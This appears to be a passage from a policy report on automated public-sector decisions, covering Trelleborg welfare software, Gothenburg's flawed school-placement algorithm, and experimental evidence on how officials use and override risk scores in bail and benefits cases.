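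Nobody has published a count of the software's wrong decisions, and outsiders struggled to look for them. Simon Vinge, chief economist at a union that represents social workers, asked in 2018 how the system reached its decisions. After he complained to the parliamentary ombudsman the following year, he received some screenshots and a flow chart, but he still could not tell what would cause a refusal. The journalist Freddi Ramel requested the source code. Trelleborg called it a trade secret, but a court ruled that it was an official document. The code was 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some apparently out of use. AlgorithmWatch could sketch a rough decision tree from the files, but could not be certain about the rules without the data they operated on.

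The only error the code revealed was a leak of personal data. The code contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently since 2017, and the municipality had released it without checking. In 2020 the municipality was still investigating how the data got there. The leak does not show whether the software wrongly refused anyone.

### School places in Gothenburg

In Trelleborg, one applicant's result does not affect another's, but a school place given to one child is no longer available to others. The fullest account of what can go wrong with school places comes from Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer and a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. Kronblad is not a neutral witness, because her son was one of the pupils and she sued the city, but the city's auditors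 later confirmed her main points about the software.

In spring 2020, Gothenburg used software to allocate school places for the first time, for about 12,000 children. Staff had previously used spreadsheets. Under Swedish law, a child should get a school their parents have chosen, unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. If a city uses distance to decide priority, it must measure the walking or cycling route. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) gives the city's own limits for the journey to school as about two kilometres for the youngest children, four for years 4 to 6 and eight for years 7 to 9. The software used the children's home addresses, the parents' lists of up to five schools, the schools' addresses and the number of places.

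The software measured distance in a straight line. A wide river runs through Gothenburg, so a school on the opposite bank can look close on a map but take an hour to reach. The city had also entered wrong addresses for some schools, and the software gave too little weight to the parents' choices.

The city published the results at four in the afternoon on 30 April, just before a long weekend. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, got places across the river in Lindholmen and would have to travel there by tram, bus and boat. Kronblad's son and his classmates got places at eight schools, some more than ten kilometres away. Four children from the same block got places at four different schools, and other children did not get a place at a school they could see from their kitchen window.

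Each misplaced child also took a seat from a child who lived near that school and now needed a place elsewhere. A mistake in one child's distance could therefore send another child to the wrong school, several displacements later. Parents could not see this from their letter, which showed only their own child's school.

The city's figures show how unusual that year was. Those for 2021 come from Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021).

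| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| Got one of their choices | 96% | 87% | 95% |
| Got none of their choices | 4% | 13% | 5% |

The city warned that 2019 and 2020 are hard to compare because parents could list only three schools in 2019. But the longer list in 2020 should have made it easier to get at least one choice, so the rise from 4% to 13% may understate how much worse the results were. Better rules were only part of the reason results recovered in 2021. The city also added places in crowded areas and had fewer children to place.

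#### Warnings, checks and corrections

Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line distances, but the authority ignored the warnings. It made only a few spot checks before it published the results. Its own rules required staff to refer any placement that went against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they did not. The person who formally made the decisions had never seen them. According to the auditors, the authority avoided a review because it worried that staff might be tempted to alter individual placements.

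By 20 May about 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had asked for a transfer. The city had begun to offer new places to about 70 children starting year 4 who had been assigned an unwanted school too far from home. The offer included families who had not appealed, and every family could choose between the old place and the new one. By early summer the city had admitted breaking its eight-kilometre limit and offered to correct the placements of 450 children. This did not help children whom the software had sent to the wrong school within the limit. In a later article for FEPS (2025), Kronblad estimates that about 700 children spent all their lower secondary years at the wrong school.

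The auditors gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism in March 2021 but recommended discharging it from liability (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021).

#### The lawsuit

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole procedure. An appeal against her son's placement could have changed only his, whereas a ruling that the code was unlawful would have forced the city to redo every placement. She argued that software had made the decisions, which the law did not yet allow in municipalities, and that it had used the wrong distances and neglected parents' choices. She had asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails and never received it, so she collected the placements and worked backwards to the rule that must have produced them.

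The city replied that the software had only supported decisions by its staff, but it submitted no evidence for this. The court ruled that, since the two sides disagreed about the facts, Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software had made the decisions. The court did not accept her analysis of the placements as sufficient proof.

The party without access to the code therefore had to prove what was in it. Kronblad points out that the court could have requested the code or shifted the burden of proof, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side can obtain the evidence, but it did neither. The administrative court of appeal declined to hear the case. When the auditors' report appeared, Kronblad sent it to the Supreme Administrative Court as new evidence, but that court also refused, without giving reasons, so no court ever examined the algorithm.

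The placements were automated decisions in the sense used here, regardless of how the city described them in court, because no official had judged them individually before they took effect. Swedish law has allowed municipalities to make such decisions since July 2022.

### Why the same mistake reaches so many people

Officials and automated systems both make mistakes, but an automated system can repeat the same mistake more widely. A traffic warden who misremembers the rules for one street will write wrong tickets until a colleague or a driver points it out, though other wardens may know the rules. If the bus cameras on a route all use a map with a mistake in it, they will all produce the same wrong ticket day after day.

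Suppose a city makes 1,000,000 automated parking checks a year and 1% of them, or 10,000, end in a wrong fine. If one in ten of the people wrongly fined objects and every objection succeeds, the city cancels 1,000 fines and the other 9,000 stand.

The city could easily fail to notice. Suppose another 40,000 checks lead to correct fines, for a total of 50,000 fines. One fine in five is then wrong, but the city has cancelled only one in 50. A manager who judges the system by successful objections would think 98% of the fines were correct, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that 99% of the checks were correct. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore recommends that municipalities track the *false discovery rate*, the share of fines that are wrong. In its own example, a system that wrongly fines only 0.2% of scanned cars would still issue about 750,000 wrong fines in 370 million scans, or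 15% of all fines. About half of that figure depends on an assumption about drivers who never object.

Wardens who made the same number of checks and were wrong equally often would also issue 10,000 wrong fines, but these would be spread more evenly. The software repeatedly wrongly fines the same people, who have something in common, such as a disabled parking card or a home on a particular street. Each of them may have to object to every fine separately.

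Facts that the system does not record cannot affect the result. Trelleborg's software passes an application to a caseworker if it finds a significant change in the data, but it cannot do so for a problem that the data do not include. Caseworkers in Kungsbacka, another Swedish municipality, feared that they would overlook concerns such as a child's welfare if their office adopted Trelleborg's way of working. Twelve of the 16 caseworkers left in protest, although the office had not introduced full automation by early 2020. The same limitation can protect people, as it did the Dutch students who had cars.

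Automation also shifts the work of checking from the city to the resident. An official has to look at the file before deciding a case. In an automated procedure, the first person to examine the result closely is often the one who receives it, and they may know very little about how it was produced. At the time of the Dutch authority's survey, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the fine, and only one told drivers they could see the photographs. In Gothenburg, nobody told the parents that software had chosen the schools. They discovered the pattern by phoning one another and comparing results.

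Residents differ in how well they can do this work. Kronblad had legal training, and Han got a television station interested. The Dutch authority is concerned about the roughly 2.5 million people in the Netherlands with low literacy, many of whom also have trouble with digital services. Some municipalities send fines only to an online government mailbox. The broadcaster NOS found that people who receive fines this way are twice as likely to get a payment reminder, because many do not know they have been fined.

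### Which of automation's benefits have been measured

The clearest figures are for speed. In Trelleborg, a decision that could once take two days now takes less than a minute, according to AlgorithmWatch. Trelleborg reported to the OECD that handling times had fallen from ten days to one. The starting points differ and both figures rely on the municipality's own account, but a large gain is plausible. Waiting nine fewer days is a real benefit to a household without money for food.

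Trelleborg's other results are harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2017, the number of people who left financial aid for work or study rose from 369 to 450, and spending on the aid fell by 11%, according to Schlyter. But the municipality also moved staff from paperwork to meetings with applicants at the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the change was due to the software. Lower spending would also be a bad sign if some of it came from wrongly refusing aid.

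New York's bus cameras have measured benefits for people other than drivers. On routes with cameras, the MTA reports average speeds 5% higher, 20% fewer collisions and 40% fewer blocked bus stops. These gains come from catching many more offenders. Reviewing the tickets more carefully would not necessarily reduce them, since an employee is already supposed to look at each ticket.

Software treats like cases alike by design, provided that the files contain the relevant facts. When officials in Gothenburg handled complaints and transfers by hand after the failure of 2020, their instructions changed during the work, so they did not treat all cases alike. An external review found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual staff members. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that the reviewers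 found no wrongly obtained place in the cases they sampled. Given the pressure on staff, the school authority had some reason to fear that they would alter placements, but it could have checked the results for errors without letting anyone change them on request.

Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a project to study approval rates and variation in benefit decisions in Swedish municipalities where software proposes a decision and a social worker may review it. Its results would apply only partly to Trelleborg, where some decisions have no such review.

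Automation could also let a city grant a benefit without an application, if its records already show who qualifies. This would help people who do not know about a benefit or cannot manage the forms. Swedish state agencies pay parental benefits and dental subsidies without human intervention, but people may still have to apply, and Trelleborg's residents must reapply every month. None of these cases shows how many more people would receive help.

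New York showed that errors can be reversed in bulk. Once the MTA had identified the faulty map and the wrong dates, it could find and cancel all 3,800 tickets, including those of drivers who had never complained. If wardens had made 3,800 separate misjudgements, it would have had to re-examine each one. In the invented example above, a city that traced its 10,000 wrong fines to one cause could also cancel the 9,000 that nobody had contested.

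School placements are harder to reverse than fines, because cancelling a fine takes nothing away from another driver. Gothenburg could have corrected the distances and run the allocation again, as Kronblad wanted, but some families would have lost places they were happy with. The city promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep, so it could only offer new places where a school had room or could make room.

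## How a score changes an official's judgment

An official who looked at every placement in Gothenburg might have noticed that the software was sending children across the river. Many governments count on this kind of check. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes human oversight as a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms. But seeing a score may change how officials judge a case. Some check less than they should, some follow the model only when it suits them, and others stop paying attention to it.

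### Accepting an output without checking it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. It leads people to make *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong output despite contradictory information, and *omission errors*, in which they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In the invented benefits office, staff who could see the flags opened 15 fewer investigations into unflagged files. If any of those 15 files contained fraud, staff made an omission error, and they will probably never find out, because nobody has a reason to open the file again.

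Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people have worked with automated aids for decades. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the research in 2012 and found the bias fairly consistent across fields. Results from public administration are more mixed.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants received a prediction along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the three experiments.

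This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still defer to them too much. The experiment would find no difference if participants accepted any official-looking advice, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Participants also encountered the algorithm only in a survey, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc caution that officials may become more deferential after long use of such a tool. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022), by contrast, found that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even among people who had been told that the algorithm did no better than laypeople.

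The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether people notice bad advice, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The two groups followed their system's recommendations equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender but still reflected the participants' own biases.

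These professionals, who worked for companies, said in interviews that they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, which a city official might not do. Their task may also have been nearly impossible, because a single recommendation to hire a man over a woman can look reasonable, and discrimination often becomes visible only across many recommendations. An official who checks cases one at a time could miss it even after reviewing each one carefully.

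### Starting from the model's number

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their own estimates towards a number they have already seen. A caseworker who would have put a family's risk at 30% might say 40% after seeing a score of 50%, even if she has learned nothing else about the family.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured how far people shift their estimates towards a score. In June 2018, Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 people arrested in the United States and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A random half of the participants also saw a risk model's prediction. All 25 people had been released, so Green and Chen knew what each had done, and they paid participants more for accurate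 estimates.

For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the weight of advice by comparing the average estimates of people who saw the score and people who didn't, rather than one person's estimates before and after seeing it. They left out 112 of the 500 defendants because the score was within five percentage points of what people estimated without it.

People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the model did alone. The more confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on staff to recognise when the model is wrong and override it.

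The experiment cannot show whether participants who moved towards the score were anchored by it or sensibly using evidence, because the score contained real information. In a second experiment, Green and Chen found that seeing a model's prediction usually made people more accurate. A cleaner test of anchoring would use a number that carries no information. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* mentions earlier research in which people trusted algorithms that were described as accurate but presented random information.

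A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In another experiment, participants who saw a risk assessment when deciding on government loans became more cautious and granted 8.3% less aid. An official deciding on a loan has to weigh the chance of default against the applicant's need, but the assessment gives a number only for the first. Homebase's score could make officials more generous, since a high risk there is a reason to help.

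### Following advice that fits

*Selective adherence* means that an official follows a model's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes. It differs from automation bias because the official does not accept all of the advice. The model then mostly strengthens the official's existing opinions.

In Green and Chen's first experiment, a score higher than people's unaided estimates influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to make a prediction higher than the score when the defendant was black. Both percentages are relative. For example, if the weight on a high score were 0.4 for white defendants, it would be about 0.5 for black defendants. If participants went above the score for 20 in 100 white defendants, they would do so for about 27 in 100 black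 defendants.

The model did not use race, but the profiles mentioned it because a judge would know it too. People could therefore treat two defendants with the same score differently because of how they responded to the score. A city that tested only the model for bias would miss this. In their second experiment, which covered loans as well as pretrial release, Green and Chen found racial bias under every presentation of the model they tested.

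None of these participants was a judge or a loan officer, and the results for officials are less consistent. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this in their third experiment, which they ran with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal. But the civil servants might also have been less prone to the bias from the start, or more careful about what they revealed in a survey.

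In *"Just Like I Thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This could protect residents from a faulty model, but it also means that a fair model would do little to correct an officer with biased intuitions.

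The results of the police study and the Joint Research Centre's study could both be true of the same person. The police officers were selective about which recommendations they followed, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Someone who accepts whatever looks plausible will reject a recommendation that goes against their intuition, but will accept a discriminatory one if nothing about it seems odd. The police study also compared recommendations that matched an officer's view with ones that didn't, whereas the Joint Research Centre's study compared whole systems.

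### Losing trust after a visible mistake

People can also rely on a model too little. In the five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

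The participants had to choose one forecaster for all later cases. A caseworker can ignore a score in one case and use it in the next, so her reaction to a mistake may be milder. But caseworkers also see a skewed sample of mistakes. Suppose a model flags a family as likely to become homeless, and the family receives help with the rent and keeps its home. The caseworker can't tell whether the help worked or the flag was a false alarm. If she assumes it was a false alarm, she will lose trust in the model faster the more often the help works.

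Some staff in an office can accept every score while others ignore them all, and the same person can rely on scores too much at some times and too little at others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to a good model therefore doesn't reliably improve its decisions, though it may serve other purposes, such as giving a resident someone to talk to.

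### When disagreement takes more work

The experiments above mostly concern what people think. But an official who thinks the model is wrong still has to act on that opinion, and the procedure can make rejecting the score harder than accepting it.

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation illustrates its "monitored" level with a manager who must give a written reason to reject a score but can accept it without writing or clicking anything. The level's definition does not require a written reason for rejection, but even without that requirement, accepting a monitored tool's output would take no effort. At the "supervised" level, the tool needs an employee's permission, so the employee must at least take an action to agree.

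A few minutes of extra work per override can affect an official's decisions. Suppose a manager handles 60 cases a day at seven minutes each, and must take five more minutes to write a reason whenever she overrides a score. If she overrides one score in ten, she spends half an hour a day on explanations, which is enough time for four more residents. She might reasonably decide to override only the scores that seem badly wrong and let many doubtful ones stand, even though nobody has told her to defer to the model.

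Requiring staff to give reasons when they disagree with a score also discourages favours and whims, and gives a reviewer something to check. A city could keep these benefits and treat both choices more equally by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff agree. This would take time, and staff might paste in the same sentence each time, but a reviewer would see who did so.

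Overriding a score also exposes an official to blame. Suppose a caseworker follows a low score and refuses help, and the family ends up in a shelter. She can point to the score. If she overrides it and a supervisor later calls the spending wasteful, the file contains her name and her reasoning. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that people may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility. An online experiment tests this poorly because its participants have no supervisor and no career at stake, so the Polish job centres provide better evidence.

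### What Polish clerks did with the computer's profile

From 2014 to 2019, local labour offices in Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three *profiles*. The first was for people who seemed close to finding work. The second covered about two-thirds of the unemployed and gave access to the widest range of help. The third covered around 30% and in practice offered almost no help.

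The system used 24 questions and filled in eight of the answers from existing records, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A clerk, officially a client counsellor, asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers from a fixed list. The system then added up points and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change. The ministry had adjusted the formula to divide people into groups of certain sizes and had not based the points on an analysis of who found work, so clerks could not have compared a profile with any measured chance of getting a job.

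Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, according to early ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The rate stayed below 4% in later years. About half of the clerks (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per clerk, so at a rate of 0.58%, a clerk with that many clients would change one or two profiles.

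Clerks had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Clerks had little time to write justifications. At one understaffed office, they interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes.

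Many of the clerks did not trust the computer. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. They attribute this partly to the policy and office conditions, and partly to the ways clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it.

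The interview gave clerks many chances to use their own judgment. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whom employers rejected for having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances. Some said they would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the clerk had to decide whether to count that as a yes. Clerks also skipped questions if they believed they knew the answer.

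The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from the unemployed, so they could not see or correct what the clerk had ticked. A clerk who knew roughly how the answers affected the result could choose the ones that led to the profile she wanted. The records would show that she had accepted the computer's profile, even though she had in effect chosen it herself.

Clerks may have had other reasons for rarely overriding the computer, besides agreeing with it or lacking the time or courage to change its result. A clerk may have shaped the answers beforehand, leaving her nothing to correct. Or she may have seen no point in changing the profile, because her office had little to offer people in any profile. The reasons probably also varied from place to place. AlgorithmWatch describes some offices where the computer's result was final and others where it was one part of a broader assessment.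 It also describes cases where clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

To find out which explanation applied, a city would need more than a log of overrides. It could look for clerks whose clients gave unusually similar answers, or for answers that changed just before the profile became final. It could also have a second clerk repeat a sample of the interviews without knowing the first result.

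### What strengthens or weakens the effect

If officials write down their own judgement before they see the score, the score cannot anchor that judgement. The caseworkers in Fribourg worked in this order. Recording a judgement first also protects against omission errors, as long as officials do it for every file and not only the flagged ones. It gives managers a record of disagreements that an override log would not contain. But it adds a step to each case, which would be hard to fit into a four-minute interview. It might also encourage selective adherence, because the official already has a written opinion for the score to confirm.

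Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may rubber-stamp a decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make a proper one. More time helps only if the official has something else to examine. For example, it would not help a Dutch enforcement officer find a disabled driver's card that the scan car's photographs do not show.

Basic training does not seem to be enough to ensure that people use a score accurately and fairly. Participants in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* had to read a tutorial and pass a test on it before starting, but they still misjudged the model and treated black and white defendants differently. Training can also influence how officials use their discretion. The Polish handbook told clerks that they could change a person's profile if the person's attitude did not match the answers given. This invited clerks to use their discretion against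 people they suspected of lying, rather than to help people whose problems did not fit the form.

Giving officials the reasons for a recommendation may not help them judge it better. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, explanations had no effect on how much police officers trusted the system. Green and Chen cite similar results from other research, in which people made no better use of a simple model than of one whose workings they could not see, and different explanations made no difference to their accuracy. An explanation may still help a resident contest a decision.

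A system could also give no score at all and instead point out the facts in a file that matter most. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse this idea mathematically. Their system sees all the facts about a case, *X*, and selects a small set of them, *I*, to show to an official who has no time to read everything. They consider two kinds of reader. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts, *X*<sub>*I*</sub>, at face value and fills in the rest with what is usual for such cases:

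P(*X* | *X*<sub>*I*</sub>)

A sophisticated reader also asks why the system selected these facts. If σ is the system's rule for selecting them, this reader's belief is

P(*X* | *X*<sub>*I*</sub>, σ(*X*) = *I*)

A system might highlight whatever is most unusual about an applicant for housing help, and show a caseworker an eviction notice and two recent moves. A naive caseworker assumes that the applicant's income is typical of people who face eviction and have moved twice. A sophisticated one reasons that the system would have highlighted an unusually low income, so the income is probably not very low. If designers expect sophisticated readers but get naive ones, the results can be arbitrarily bad. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, and such a design is also much easier to compute.

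In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home more than halved the simulated reader's losses from wrong beliefs, compared with always showing the same facts. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Showing fewer facts can help because a true fact can mislead. For example, a new kitchen suggests an expensive house, so a reader may do better without that fact if the house is cheap for other reasons.

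No real people took part, and the model assumes that the designer and the reader want the same thing. But a city that wanted to spend less on housing help could highlight mainly the facts that count against applicants. The caseworker would see only true facts and have no score to disagree with, so her decision would not count as an override even if she completely resisted the system's influence.

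## What happens to people when officials can overrule the model

A city can leave a decision to its officials, show them a model's output first, or let the model decide. To find out which is best for residents, researchers have to track what happens to people after the decision, such as whether a defendant returns to court or a child ends up in hospital. They have done this mostly for bail and child protection, where officials, like Homebase caseworkers, receive a score and can depart from it.

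### Why the model alone is hard to assess

Researchers can compare officials' decisions with and without a model by withholding its score at random. Assessing the model alone is harder, because agencies rarely let a model make such decisions and their records lack some of the outcomes needed to simulate what would happen if it did. A court learns whether defendants commit crimes before trial only if it releases them. An agency that takes a child into care never learns what would have happened at home. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because past decisions determine which outcomes they can observe.

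Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 120 of them. Suppose a model would also release 800 people, including 700 of those the judges released, and that 90 of these 700 were rearrested. The judges detained the other 100 people the model would release, so no one knows how many of them would have been rearrested. The model's total could be anywhere from 90 to 190, which is between 30 fewer rearrests than under the judges and 70 more.

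An analyst could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released by using the records of similar defendants whom judges did release. But a judge may have detained someone because of a fact that is not in the data, such as a threat against a witness, and the released defendants may then be less dangerous than the person detained.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) made the early case for using an algorithm without a judge. It used arrests in New York City to compare judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites the study as influential evidence that an algorithm can do substantially better than a bail judge working alone. The 2018 study does not show how the algorithm compares with a judge who has seen its score.

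### One judge in Dane County, with and without a score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a risk assessment in a random half of cases. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* was the first analysis of this trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 cases to compare all three arrangements. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

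| | Judge alone | Judge with the assessment | Assessment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants given cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 100% |

The assessment raised the rate at which the judge agreed with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without the assessment, the judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases, so retained influence was about 19% (5.6 / 30.1) if no changes cancelled out. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, but automating the decisions would have raised it from about a quarter to more than a third.

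The random assignment also shows whether the judge's decisions improved, even though nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose the judge releases 750 of 1,000 defendants without the assessment, and 150 of them commit a crime. With the assessment, the judge releases 750 of another 1,000, and 130 commit a crime. The two groups of 1,000 are alike on average, so the defendants detained in the second group probably include about 20 more people who would have committed a crime and 20 fewer who would not.

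In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would not have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved.

The assessment alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The researchers could conclude this despite some missing outcomes because the assessment was mostly harsher than the judge. When the judge had not seen the assessment, the two disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the assessment recommended cash bail, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. It is missing for the other 89, but the conclusion holds whatever the outcomes in such cases would have been.

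Whether that makes the judge preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new violent crime, the data favour the judge if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one release that leads to such a crime. For missed court dates, the unnecessary bail must be at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that leads to a missed date. Below these values, the data do not show which is better, so the trial cannot settle the question for someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail.

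*Better Together?* points out that the trial covered only one judge, so it cannot show how much judges differ. But its small effect is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on such tools in criminal justice, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Its 62 bail judges all saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

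The researchers dealt with the selective labels problem by comparing judges. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, and their cases come close to showing what would happen if every defendant went free. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again (standard error 1.0 percentage points). They repeated this for defendants below various scores to estimate how the algorithm would perform at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so that judges did not look worse just for being lenient.

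An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points). About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14.1 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%. Following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates.

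The judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%, or about 13 incidents per 100 defendants overall. Releasing everybody would have lowered the rate to an estimated 14.7%, but it would have led to more incidents, about 14.7 per 100 defendants.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and used the facts in the score similarly, so their advantage seems to come from facts the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

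A court could not easily reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to tell reliably who is good. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases helped predict performance in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were better. The only significant predictor was a previous career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 11.8).

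These results depend on what counts as a good decision. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant was caring for a child would count as less accurate, even if many people would approve. The researchers looked for signs of such motives by repeating the analysis for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, and for more and less serious charges. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

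The Dane County trial and the mid-Atlantic study tested different things, which may be why the first seems to favour the judge and the second the algorithm. In Dane County, following the assessment alone would have meant cash bail for many more people than the judge required to post it. The mid-Atlantic study set the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so it tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still do more harm if its threshold is too strict. The Dane County judge may also have been better than most.

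### Defendants with the same score and different outcomes

Officials who override a model can also treat people unequally. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises Albright (2019), which found that the gap in detention between black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after the state introduced algorithmic recommendations. The gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Even if the ratings had been fair, a black defendant would have been less likely to benefit from a favourable one.

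Discretion can also narrow such gaps. When Angelova and colleagues compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial differences in release rates than the algorithm would have had. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the court did not face a simple trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment.

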